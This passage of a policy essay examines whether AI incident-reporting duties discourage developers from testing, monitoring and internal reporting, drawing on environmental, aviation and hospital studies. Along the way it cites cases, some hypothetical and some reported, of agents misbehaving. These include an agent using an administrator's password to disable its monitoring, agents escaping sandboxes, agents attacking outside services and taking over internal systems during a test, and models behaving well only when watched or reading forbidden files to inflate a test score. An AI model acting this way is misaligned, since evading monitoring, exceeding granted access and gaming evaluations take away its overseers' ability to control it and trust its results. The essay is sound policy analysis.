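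The trade-off would also disappear if the government could make companies do the right amount of testing. In practice, its rules require only some of the tests that matter. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

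AI incident reports differ from this model because they contain only bad news and go to an authority, which may keep them confidential. A bad result harms a developer less if it stays confidential, so confidential reporting should discourage less testing. A developer can still publish its good results, but customers will be suspicious of silence only if they know that a test exists and that a careful developer would have run it.

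### Monitoring that produces evidence

Monitoring can prevent misconduct, but it can also leave records that help the authorities prove the misconduct it fails to prevent. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) analysed this problem for companies that are criminally liable for what their employees do.

Imagine a company whose employees would commit ten frauds a year if nobody watched them. The authorities detect 10% of the frauds and fine the company $10 million for each, so it expects to pay $10 million a year in fines. Monitoring prevents four of the frauds, but the records it creates raise the chance of detecting each of the other six to 30%. The company then expects to pay $18 million, so it is better off not monitoring. Doubling the fine would only double the $8 million difference. But if monitoring prevented eight of the ten frauds, the company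 would expect to pay only $6 million and would have good reason to monitor.

Monitoring software will probably reduce an AI developer's legal exposure if it stops most misbehaving agents before they cause damage, but may increase it if it only records what they did.

Hamdani and Klement reach a similar conclusion about professional firms, which a criminal conviction can put out of business, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. They show that such harsh penalties might discourage these firms from monitoring for misconduct, and that civil fines might deter misconduct better in some conditions.

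*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies companies that don't know whether they are breaking pollution rules until they investigate. The brewer Coors, for example, discovered during a costly review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state's health department used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

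Suppose a leak does $3 million of harm. The regulator has a 30% chance of finding it if the company has investigated, because the investigation leaves documents behind, and a 15% chance if it hasn't. For a company that knows about the leak to take the harm fully into account, the fine must be $10 million, which makes the expected fine $3 million. But for a company that hasn't investigated, the expected fine is only $1.5 million.

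If the leak would cost $2 million to repair, society would gain $1 million from the repair. But the company would spend $2 million to avoid an expected fine of $1.5 million, so it prefers not to know. If the repair would cost $4 million, the leak isn't worth repairing, and investigating only doubles the company's expected fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that both effects lead to too little investigation under strict liability. A negligence rule removes only the second effect, because the company pays nothing for leaks that aren't worth repairing.

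### Making ignorance more expensive

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining companies more if they haven't investigated. In the leak example, the fine would stay at $10 million for a company that had investigated and rise to $20 million for one that hadn't. Each would then expect to pay $3 million, so a company would no longer save money by not investigating. Arlen's similar solution tied the fine to how much the company monitored.

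Regulators seldom know how hard a company has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging it indirectly, for example from how the violation came to light. Companies that investigate tend to leave documents, so a regulator could charge less when it finds a violation through such documents. In their illustration, documents play a part in 70% of detections at companies that have investigated and 20% at those that haven't. For the $3 million leak, a fine of $4 million with documents and $24 million without them would make the expected fine $3 million in both cases. (One of their fines is corrected here to make the sums work.)

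This rule would be awkward for incident reporting, because a developer whose files proved that it had known about an incident and hidden it would pay the smaller fine. Giving the discount to developers that report, which is another of the paper's proposals, would make more sense. But developers could then disclose minor incidents to draw attention away from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico see the same danger with polluters.

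Their remaining proposal is an extra fine for any violation that a company would have repaired if it had known about it. This reverses the usual approach in criminal law, which punishes a company more if it knew about a problem. An AI law could apply the same idea to the agent that used an administrator's password to switch off its monitoring software. Changing the password would have been easy, so a developer that had never checked whether agents could reach it would face a larger fine. The authority would still have to decide which checks a competent developer should have made.

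### The chemical studies and other evidence

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has long imposed a duty that depends on what chemical companies know. They must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA began an audit programme that capped penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should already have submitted, and the companies handed over a large backlog.

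The backlog is only weak evidence against the theory that reporting duties discourage testing. It shows that companies still tested chemicals under the duty, but they had not reported these studies. If they expected to keep bad results to themselves, the duty gave them little reason to avoid testing. Some companies may instead have misunderstood what counted as a substantial risk. The backlog also can't show how many tests companies decided not to run, because those tests produced no results to report.

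Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested part of the theory in a laboratory experiment with 180 students. Each student chose the probability of an accident and earned less for choosing a lower one. An audit had a 60% chance of uncovering an accident, in which case the student was fined $2.50, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50.

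In one version, students learned for free whether an accident had happened and could confess for $1.50. The expected number of accidents was 91.2, almost the same as the 91.7 when they could not confess. In another version, they had to pay 20 cents to find out. The experimenters cut the charge for confessing to 97 cents to make finding out worthwhile, and many students paid the 20 cents. But the expected number of accidents rose to 98.5, because confessing now cost less and some students took more risk.

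A government that rewards companies for looking for problems may have to accept that they will be somewhat less careful. In Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, however, the stakes were small and the students chose whether to report. The two researchers believe the same trade-offs would appear under mandatory reporting, but they did not test this.

Field studies of environmental rules support the same conclusion. Some American states protect companies that audit themselves, either by keeping the audits out of court (evidentiary privilege) or by waiving penalties for violations they report (immunity). Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They attribute the reductions to more self-auditing, although they measured pollution and government inspections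 rather than the audits themselves.

The EPA reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Murphy and Stranlund cite a 2004 study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, which found that this policy encouraged companies to look for violations and disclose them. It also found that the disclosed violations were minor compared with those EPA inspectors found. Companies may have looked mainly where they expected to find little, or reported only the small problems they found.

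None of these studies counted tests before and after a reporting duty began. The evidence suggests that companies respond to the legal consequences of knowing about a problem, but it doesn't show how much testing an AI reporting law would prevent.

### Should evaluations be exempt?

Testing a model for deception means trying to make it deceive. If a developer had to report every instance of deception it provoked, it would file more reports the harder it tested, while a careless rival that never ran such tests would file none. This is a good argument for SB 53's exemption for deception during tests designed to provoke it. In the password example, exempting the test result would remove the $20 million reporting cost, so the developer would run the test.

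In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share far more with governments, other developers and independent experts, including safety evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and near misses. They argue that a legal duty to report evaluation results could deter developers from speeding up development at the expense of safety.

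A developer might decide not to run a test if it expected officials to ask why it had released a model despite alarming results. A duty to report every evaluation, including those with good results, would make skipped tests harder to hide, because officials could see which developers had not looked for a known danger. It would not help with dangers that no developer had yet thought to test for.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers should receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. This could offset part of the cost of reporting. If access to rivals' findings were worth more than $5 million to the developer for each flaw it reported, the net cost of a report would fall below $15 million and the password test would again be worth running.

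The events of 2026 weaken the case for broadly exempting testing from reporting duties. During a test for which OpenAI had switched off its agents' usual filters, the agents attacked Hugging Face, so a model can be more dangerous during an evaluation than when customers use it. If a law exempted everything that happens during tests, developers would not have to report tests that harmed outsiders, and they would have a reason to label more of their work as testing.

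A better rule would require developers to report only what a model does outside the test environment. Suppose the password test has a 1% chance of letting the agent escape, and reporting an escape would again cost the developer $20 million. The expected reporting cost is $0.2 million, so the developer still gains $1.3 million by running the test. The developer can reduce the expected cost by building a more secure sandbox, which is a much better response than testing less.

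The law would have to define where the test environment ends. If it ended at the edge of the company's network, the developer would not have to report agents that took over its internal systems. With the boundary at the sandbox, OpenAI would probably have had to report the takeover of its Artifactory service in early July if agents were responsible, and other developers could have learned from it.

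### Promises to monitor

Under the monitoring rule that OpenAI requested from California, developers would know more and, if incidents were suitably defined, would also have more to report. Requiring all developers to monitor has an advantage over relying on promises, because a developer that chooses to monitor closely will discover more embarrassing incidents than a rival that barely looks. If OpenAI's monitoring had been poorer, it would probably have had fewer losses of control to acknowledge to California's investigators.

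SB 53 penalises large developers for departing from their own safety frameworks. This gives them a legal reason to carry out the testing and monitoring they have promised, but also a reason to promise less in the next version of their frameworks.

Even a compulsory monitoring rule would leave developers many choices about how to monitor. Suppose monitoring software gives every agent action a risk score from 0 to 100. Staff might see 20 alerts a week if it flags scores above 95, and 400 if it flags scores above 80. Both settings count as monitoring, but a developer that wants to know less can choose 95. It can also delete its logs early or assign only one engineer to read all the alerts.

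One answer is to start the reporting period when the developer discovered the incident or should have discovered it, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse. But courts would judge with hindsight, and signs that look obvious after an attack may have been hidden among hundreds of false alarms. The law would need a reasonably clear minimum standard for monitoring to avoid punishing developers who miss incidents in good faith.

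### Developers' own reasons to test

Developers would run many tests regardless of the law. They need to know whether a model works, business customers ask for evidence that it is safe, and an agent that deletes its users' files will not sell well. In the password example, the test is still worth running despite the $20 million reporting cost if its commercial benefit exceeds $0.5 million.

There is good reason to doubt that a reporting duty would end testing, because developers particularly want to measure abilities they might sell or need to control, such as finding security flaws. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after its responders discovered the compromise of Artifactory, which suggests that it valued the results highly. But SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report what the tests revealed, so the episode is a poor guide to what it would have done under a stricter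 law.

Companies have less commercial reason to test for flaws that customers would not notice. A model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being watched may satisfy users for a long time. Testing for this brings in few sales, and a bad result could delay a profitable launch. A reporting duty is therefore more likely to deter a company from running this test than from testing coding ability.

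A developer can also keep running a test for commercial reasons but learn less from it. Suppose an agent scores unusually well on a hacking test, perhaps because it read files it should not have been able to reach. The developer needs only the score to compare its models. Investigating would take an engineer another day and might leave the company with an incident to report.

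## How outside duties affect reporting inside an organisation

Even a developer that tests and monitors its agents well may not learn of an incident unless the engineer who spots it tells someone. Staff consider their own jobs when deciding whether to speak up, and a reporting duty imposed on their employer can change their decision. Airlines and hospitals have faced this problem for decades, and many now promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes. The best-known evidence that punishment discourages reporting comes from Dutch air traffic control, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

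### Error, habit and recklessness

*Just culture* is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that staff report, while punishing recklessness and intentional harm. A common version sorts conduct into three kinds. An error is an unintended slip, so the manager consoles the person and fixes whatever made the slip easy to make. A risky habit is a shortcut whose danger people have stopped noticing, often because everyone takes it. The manager coaches the person and tries to remove the reason for the shortcut. Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and the manager punishes it.

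In the case of the agent that used an administrator's password to switch off its monitoring software, the type of human fault depends on why the password was within reach. If an engineer had pasted it into the wrong file, that was an error. If the whole team kept passwords in shared files because the official password store was slow, that was a risky habit. If someone knew that agents were searching for passwords and left this one accessible to meet a launch date, that was probably recklessness.

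An employer could promise never to punish anyone, but few people would accept that after a serious accident. Dekker (2008) writes in *Just culture* that employers and regulators "want to know everything that happened, but cannot accept everything that happened".

### Who draws the line

Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is. Guidance on just culture usually has managers ask whether the person intended the result or knowingly broke a procedure, and whether the training was deficient. Dekker points out that each answer needs a further judgement. Experienced staff adapt written procedures all the time, because no procedure fits every situation, and anyone who calls this a "violation" has already sided with the rule against the worker.

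In one of Dekker's examples, a British heart surgeon moved to New Zealand, where three of the surgeon's patients died and prosecutors brought manslaughter charges. The deaths could also have led to an inquiry into how the country checks foreign surgeons' skills, or into why the hospital provided only medical students as assistants. Punishing the surgeon would leave both problems in place.

In the password case, the manager who set the launch date might call the engineer reckless, while the engineer might say the date left no time for the fix. If that manager decides whose account to accept, probably no one will question the launch date, and engineers who expect this have good reason not to report the next incident.

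Dekker considers several other people who could decide. A judge could vet a prosecutor's case before it goes ahead. A prosecutor based inside the aviation regulator would understand the work better, but the regulator might want to hide its own failings. A professional board might sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation. Dekker recommends that companies have a safety department separate from line management and give a say to colleagues who do the same job.

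This argument is strong for doubtful cases, but it doesn't justify a company dropping the categories. They give staff something to appeal to when a manager treats them unfairly. Some cases are also clear whoever judges them, such as that of an engineer who sold the password, which no arrangement would excuse.

European air traffic guidance supports a narrower version of Dekker's point. According to *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022), controllers suffer less anxiety in countries with clear, agreed arrangements about who decides. This conclusion is based on a comparison of countries' arrangements, and lower anxiety does not show that controllers report more.

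### A duty with protection attached

European aviation law combines compulsory reporting with protection for the person who reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires individuals as well as organisations to report. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, ground handlers and certain others must report listed kinds of dangerous event within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority, and must also analyse the events, correct the dangers it finds and keep staff informed of what it has done.

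The protection varies with who might act against the person reporting:

| Possible threat | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | May not disadvantage staff because of what a report contains; must restrict access to names | Serious misconduct |
| Disciplinary or administrative proceedings | Nobody may use the report against its author or the people it mentions | Serious misconduct |
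| Prosecution | The state does not pursue unintentional breaches it knows of only through reports | Serious misconduct; national criminal law takes precedence |
| Lawsuit by a victim | None | National law decides |

Serious misconduct here means wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, where this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Under the preamble, someone who was required to report an event but deliberately didn't should also lose protection if a colleague's report mentions them. Two controllers who saw the same near miss therefore each have a reason to report it, in case the other does.

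The regulation only partly resolves Dekker's question about who decides. Employers must consult staff representatives before they write their internal just culture rules, and each member state must name a body that staff can complain to. About five years after the regulation took effect, the Commission had found that 11 member states had not named one. Courts still decide what counts as severe disregard. Dekker had objected to the previous directive because it also left this kind of decision to courts.

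The number of reports entering the EU's central database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to about 291,000 in 2019, more than the growth in air traffic would explain. But the regulation also extended the reporting duty to more organisations and standardised the forms, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from protecting staff.

The American AI laws place their reporting duties on the developer, so an engineer who notices an incident and tells nobody does not break SB 53's reporting rule. That rule also does not protect engineers who speak up, although whistleblower law covers some staff.

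### How the duty reaches the engineer

Suppose an on-call engineer reports incidents to a team leader, who tells an incident manager, who tells the lawyers. If each person passes on 90% of the incidents they should, the lawyers hear of 73% (0.9³). If a new reporting duty makes each of them a little more cautious, so that they pass on only 75%, the lawyers hear of 42%. These invented figures illustrate how a small change in individual behaviour can deprive a company of much of its information.

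Legal advice can reduce reporting inside an organisation. Lawyers who handle cyberattacks already tell investigators to write little down and to use the phone. If a developer's lawyers gave engineers the same advice, engineers would stop posting messages such as "the agent killed the monitor again" in the team's chat, and the next shift would not know to watch for the problem.

People also stop making records after seeing them used in court. After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand that killed four people, investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, who had charged the pilots with manslaughter. According to Dekker, who cites a 1999 magazine article, other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights, and the country changed its law to restrict use of the recordings. Dekker does not say how many pilots did this, but the case is evidence of what people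 did, which is rarer in this field than evidence of what they say they would do.

Staff may also fear blame for triggering a report to the state. An engineer who writes that an agent escaped may set off a 15-day reporting deadline, occupy colleagues for weeks and delay a launch. The engineer may also become a witness, since Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI demands the names of staff who raised concerns. European aviation authorities, by contrast, are not allowed to record names in their national databases.

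Bonuses can make this worse. A manager who loses $20,000 if the team has more than two reportable incidents in a year would find it much easier to persuade the team that a third was "just part of the test" than to prevent it. Even without a bonus, managers may dislike a rising count. When safety staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport began asking controllers to report aircraft and vehicles that were wrongly on a runway, reports rose and "the executives were not pleased", according to Brüggen and Smeitink (2014), who were closely involved in the work. The safety staff kept collecting reports because they finally had good data.

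A duty to report can also make it easier for staff to speak up. A mechanic who reports a colleague's mistake because the law requires it does not have to defend doing so as a personal choice. A new duty may lead a company to set up a clear reporting channel where staff previously had to guess whom to tell. Executives who could be penalised for a missed report have a reason to ask about incidents they once preferred not to hear about. The effect probably depends a lot on how managers treat the first few people who come forward, because their colleagues will be watching.

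### The prosecution at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, controllers at Schiphol cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 for take-off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 in time to stop, and nobody was hurt.

*B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, and the national transport safety board both investigated the incident and found similar weaknesses. The buttons on a new control panel were ambiguous, the assistant controller had no ground radar screen, and the person coaching the trainee controller was also supervising the tower. LVNL made 23 recommendations, all about the system.

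Prosecutors nevertheless charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with endangering people or property. The first court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

Controllers were furious. LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, later recalled that they refused to report their own serious incidents, saying, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket" (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *Report on the Aviation Symposium*, 2024).

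### Where the 50% figure comes from

Many accounts state that incident reports fell by half. Dekker takes the figure from a 2002 article by Ruitenberg in a magazine for controllers. Moxon, writing in *Flight International*, attributes it to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The SKYbrary article gives no source. All of these accounts concern one organisation, LVNL, and LVNL (2024) explains that its case allowed the effect to be shown in numbers to the Dutch government, the European Commission and Eurocontrol. The figure therefore probably goes back to LVNL's own records, and the accounts are probably not separate confirmations of it.

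Brüggen and Smeitink describe a significant drop only in reports of serious incidents in which LVNL itself was involved. According to the Public Prosecution Service, these reports roughly halved. The scale on Brüggen and Smeitink's chart stops at 45, so the drop was a few dozen reports at most, and a halving could easily be chance if the counts were small. To use invented numbers, a drop from 12 to 6 could easily be chance, whereas a drop from 40 to 20 would be hard to explain that way.

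The chart covers only 2000 to 2002. Prosecutors brought charges about two years after the incident, so the chart includes little or no time before the case began. LVNL was also correcting the faults its investigators had found, which may have reduced incidents as well as reports. An independent count of incidents, for instance from radar recordings, would have helped distinguish a fall in incidents from a fall in reporting, but the figure was published without one.

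The accounts also disagree about when reporting fell. LVNL says it fell after the convictions in 2002, while the SKYbrary article places the fall during the years of legal proceedings. The appeal court gave its verdict in November 2002, so any fall visible in the chart must have happened mostly before then. If the prosecution did deter controllers from reporting, the charges and the first trial probably had that effect before the final verdict.

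Fear of prosecution is still the most plausible explanation, given what controllers said at the time. Reporting also recovered after about five years, according to Brüggen and Smeitink. But LVNL calls this one of the few reported cases of its kind in air traffic control, so any general claim that prosecution discourages reporting relies heavily on a few dozen reports from one employer.

The prosecution began with the Delta captain's complaint to the aviation police, not with a controller's report. A promise like the one in the European regulation, to ignore breaches that the state learns of only through reports, would therefore not have protected the three controllers. Their colleagues stopped reporting anyway, which suggests that staff respond to a prosecution without examining how it started.

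Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the case, saw it as a solid start for just culture. Nienhuis thought the prosecution was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out altogether. Ideally, Nienhuis wanted the industry and its inspectors to take enough responsibility that prosecutors would have nothing left to do.

Dutch practice has since moved towards that ideal. LVNL now informs the prosecutors directly after a serious event and later sends them its conclusions. It has published a list of its serious incidents online since 2014, and prosecutors use the list to check that it follows them up, according to LVNL's *Safety Communication*. Prosecutors generally act only in cases of intent or gross negligence, and LVNL reports that they have brought no cases in commercial aviation for more than ten years. It credits the arrangement with an excellent reporting culture.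 LVNL wrote that in a submission recommending its methods to others, so it is an interested party, but the prosecutors also describe relations as much better.

### Other reasons for silence

Fear of prosecution may matter less than the Schiphol case suggests. Houtman's (2009) master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, drew on 57 interviews with pilots, controllers, police, judges and others. Interviewees seldom gave fear of a judicial investigation as their first reason for not reporting. They also mentioned shame and the difficulty of filing a report. Houtman had moved from the Dutch aviation police to LVNL and was supervised by Dekker. The finding deserves some weight because one might have expected a thesis written from that position to put more emphasis on prosecution.

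Pilots and controllers told Houtman that they reported the incidents that recorders would reveal anyway, just as companies in the economic models report only what is likely to come out. Houtman's thesis still concludes, mainly from interviews and questionnaires, that tougher use of criminal law makes staff less willing to report. It also charts safety reports at one airline that had an accident followed by a prosecution, but a single airline is limited evidence for a general claim.

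No one knows how many air traffic incidents go unreported. Paul Wilson, a Eurocontrol official, told FlightGlobal he believed that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported, but this is not a measured rate.

Staff can stay silent even when no court is involved. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who meant to reverse a patient's paralysis at the end of an operation but injected more of the paralysing drug, because the two vials had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was not harmed. When the anaesthetist told colleagues, they said they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none had spoken up before.

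Workplace injuries allow a better test, because injured workers often have medical records that researchers can compare with the employer's log. Studies of this kind, including one by Probst and others in 2008, have linked unrecorded injuries to *safety climate*, the staff's shared sense of how much their managers care about safety. A poor climate could plausibly discourage workers from reporting injuries, but the link does not prove that it does. A manager who neglects safety may also neglect the paperwork, so an injury could go unrecorded even though the worker reported it.

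RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The case revived the argument about prosecution in American hospitals, and nursing organisations warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from admitting errors. Dekker describes similar charges against three nurses in Denver in 1998 and one in Wisconsin in 2006.

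The nurses' alarm is good evidence that they were afraid, but weak evidence of how the verdict affected reporting. Hospital executives' promises to report serious injuries did not reliably predict what hospitals did, and nurses' predictions that they will hide errors could be just as unreliable. A proper test would compare reports of drug errors in Tennessee with those in other states, before and after the verdict. It would also need a separate count of the errors, perhaps from the electronic cabinets that log which drugs nurses take out.

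### What AI laboratories disclose

AI developers publish little about how staff should raise an incident internally. In an index with entries up to late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had unpublished internal rules, and the American reporting duties had not yet begun.

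Two developers gave the institute more detail in a survey. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalating an incident, named response leads and on-call rotas. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a written emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the past year. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither covers how managers treat an engineer who raises a false alarm or admits to causing the problem.

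OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold does not ensure that staff recognise a serious problem or that leaders understand it. Its on-call staff found the agents' message board in June but saw no need to stop the test, and their leaders still did not understand the problem in early July. Nothing published suggests that the staff were afraid to speak, and they may have misjudged what they saw. A just culture would not have corrected such a misjudgement, but it might have helped afterwards, when investigators needed the same people to explain their advice candidly.

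European rules will make such explanations more important. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, serious incident reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Someone will have to ask the on-call engineer why the test continued, and the engineer will want to know who decides whether the answer describes an error or negligence. The answer may also be disputed. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the people and agents involved in an incident may not leave a single true account of it.

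Outsiders would need to know how many incidents staff raise, how long each takes to reach a senior manager and what happens to those who raise them to learn whether the new duties help or harm internal reporting. The leading developers do not seem to have published figures on any of this. A developer could collect some by planting harmless fake incidents, such as a scripted agent that appears to disable its monitoring, and counting how many reach the incident manager. If 40 out of 50 did so before New York's duty begins in January 2027 and only 30 out of 50 did a year later, the developer would have reason to worry. But because a planted incident is nobody's fault, the test could not measure how willing engineers are to report their own mistakes.

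## What a high number of reports says about safety

If a developer persuaded its engineers to report every incident they saw, the state would receive more reports from it, and outsiders might conclude that its agents had become more dangerous. But the number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report, so it can change while safety stays the same. Studies of hospitals, building sites and airlines suggest that raw counts are a poor guide to danger, but give only limited support to the idea that a high count is a good sign.

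### Two laboratories

The basic relationship is:

reports = incidents × reporting rate

Consider two invented AI laboratories:

| | Incidents | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Laboratory B | 400 | 10% | 40 |

The authority sees only the last column. Laboratory B has four times as many incidents as Laboratory A but appears twice as safe. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because many combinations of incidents and reporting rates would produce the same count. Watching the count over time doesn't solve it. If Laboratory A's reports rise from 80 to 100, it may have had 25 more incidents, or its staff may have started to report every incident.

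The number of incidents also depends on how much people use a system, as Abraham and colleagues point out. A laboratory that runs twice as many agents as another will have roughly twice as many incidents if the agents are equally safe.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports a study of drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected well-led units to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting errors that harmed patients and those that could have. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

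The better-led units had more recorded errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74. Edmondson attributed this to staff being more willing to admit mistakes under a supportive manager. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit.

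With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson acknowledges that the data can't separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. The study is good evidence that openness can raise an error count, but it doesn't establish that the open units were safer.

### English hospitals

English hospitals send incident reports to a national database. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of reports from all the country's acute hospitals. Hospitals that filed more reports did better in staff surveys on safety culture and had better risk-management ratings. The number of reports had no apparent link with death rates.

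*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison when reporting was far more common, using 2011 figures from 148 trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. Reports per 100 admissions had almost no correlation with death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were (−0.01). Trusts filed somewhat more reports where staff said managers encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat fewer where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The stronger of these two links accounts for about 7% of the variation in reporting rates between trusts.

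Howell and colleagues compared each trust's number of reports with the share of its staff who said in a survey that they had seen an incident in the past month, and found almost no relationship (0.09). If counts mainly reflected danger, trusts where more staff saw incidents should have filed noticeably more reports.

The study's summary also says that trusts with more reports faced fewer negligence claims, but its tables show no significant link between claims and total reports. That finding is therefore weak evidence that openness prevents lawsuits.

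The links with culture are much weaker than in Edmondson's study, probably in part because a trust's average combines open wards with fearful ones. Edmondson's investigators also looked for errors every day, whereas the national database depends on staff to send reports. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 review that found the database captured only about 5% of errors that harmed patients. Very small studies like Edmondson's are also more likely to produce large correlations by chance.

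The lack of a link between the number of reports and death rates is hard to interpret. Most patients who die in hospital die of their illness, and Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak relationship between the adjusted death rate and avoidable deaths. A trust could become much safer without a visible change in that rate.

### Minor accidents and deaths

Workplace deaths are a better check, because employers can rarely hide them and a larger share result from accidents. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, compared fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finland from 1977 to 1991. In construction, the two moved in opposite directions, and the relationship was statistically significant. An inspector who relied on the non-fatal count would have tended to judge the years with more deaths as safer.

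Underreporting could explain this. Construction deaths were also more frequent when there was less building, and workers who feared for their jobs in a slump might not have reported minor injuries. But Saloniemi and Oksanen favour the explanation that fatal and minor accidents have different causes. They add that non-fatal statistics depend partly on how people decide what to record. With 15 years of data from one country, it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes.

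Airlines seem at first to offer a striking case for candour. Barnett and Wang (2000), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, compared major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal events per flight tended to have a lower risk of passenger death:

| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
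|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

The relationship is strongest for serious accidents, which are very hard to hide. If candour explained it, it should be strongest for the minor incidents that an airline can most easily leave unreported.

Chance is a more likely explanation. The article gives no significance test. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be significant. The seven largest established airlines and their predecessors had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang calculated that luck could account for the differences in risk between these airlines. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of which safety data to give the American public, reproduces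 the correlations and warns readers not to take them literally.

*Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) later compared years instead of airlines. From 1987 to 2006, the correlation between the accident rate and the risk of death was again slightly negative, at −0.18 per departure and −0.13 per flight hour. Barnett's explanation, which is unrelated to reporting, is that a non-fatal accident can be evidence of good safety. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. The accident rate counts this landing the same as a crash that kills everyone on board.

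The hospital studies are therefore about people's willingness to report, while the airline figures are about whether minor events predict deaths at all. An AI regulator faces both problems. Even a complete count of agents that briefly evaded monitoring might not predict which developer would have a catastrophe.

### When a high count means danger

A high count can also mean that a company is dangerous. If both invented laboratories reported 80% of their incidents, Laboratory A would file 80 reports and Laboratory B would file 320, and the count would rank them correctly.

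A company can use the idea that more reports mean a better culture to excuse any result. If its reports double, it can credit its staff's openness, and if they halve the next year, it can credit its safety work. OpenAI reportedly acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California, and it could likewise attribute that number to careful monitoring. That might be partly true, but each incident would still be a failure to control an agent.

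A company could test whether a rise in reports reflects greater willingness to report by predicting the effects of a reporting campaign before it starts. For example, it might predict that reports of near misses will double while reports of serious incidents stay about level. If reports of serious incidents double too, the company should investigate whether its agents have become more dangerous before it treats the increase as a success.

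### Telling the cases apart

That prediction relies on the mix of serious and minor reports. Suppose a laboratory has 20 serious incidents and 180 minor ones, and staff report 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the minor ones. Then either a campaign raises those rates to 90% and 60%, or the number of incidents doubles:

| | Serious reports | Minor reports | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 16 | 36 | 31% |
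| Staff report more | 18 | 108 | 14% |
| Incidents double | 32 | 72 | 31% |

Total reports roughly double in both cases, but the share that are serious drops only when staff become more open. Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in England. Patient falls made up a smaller share of reports at hospitals that reported more, which suggests that staff there were reporting a wider range of incidents. The test fails if staff report serious incidents no more readily than minor ones, as in the American hospital review. A company could also lower the serious share by filing trivial reports, so the number of serious reports matters more than their share.

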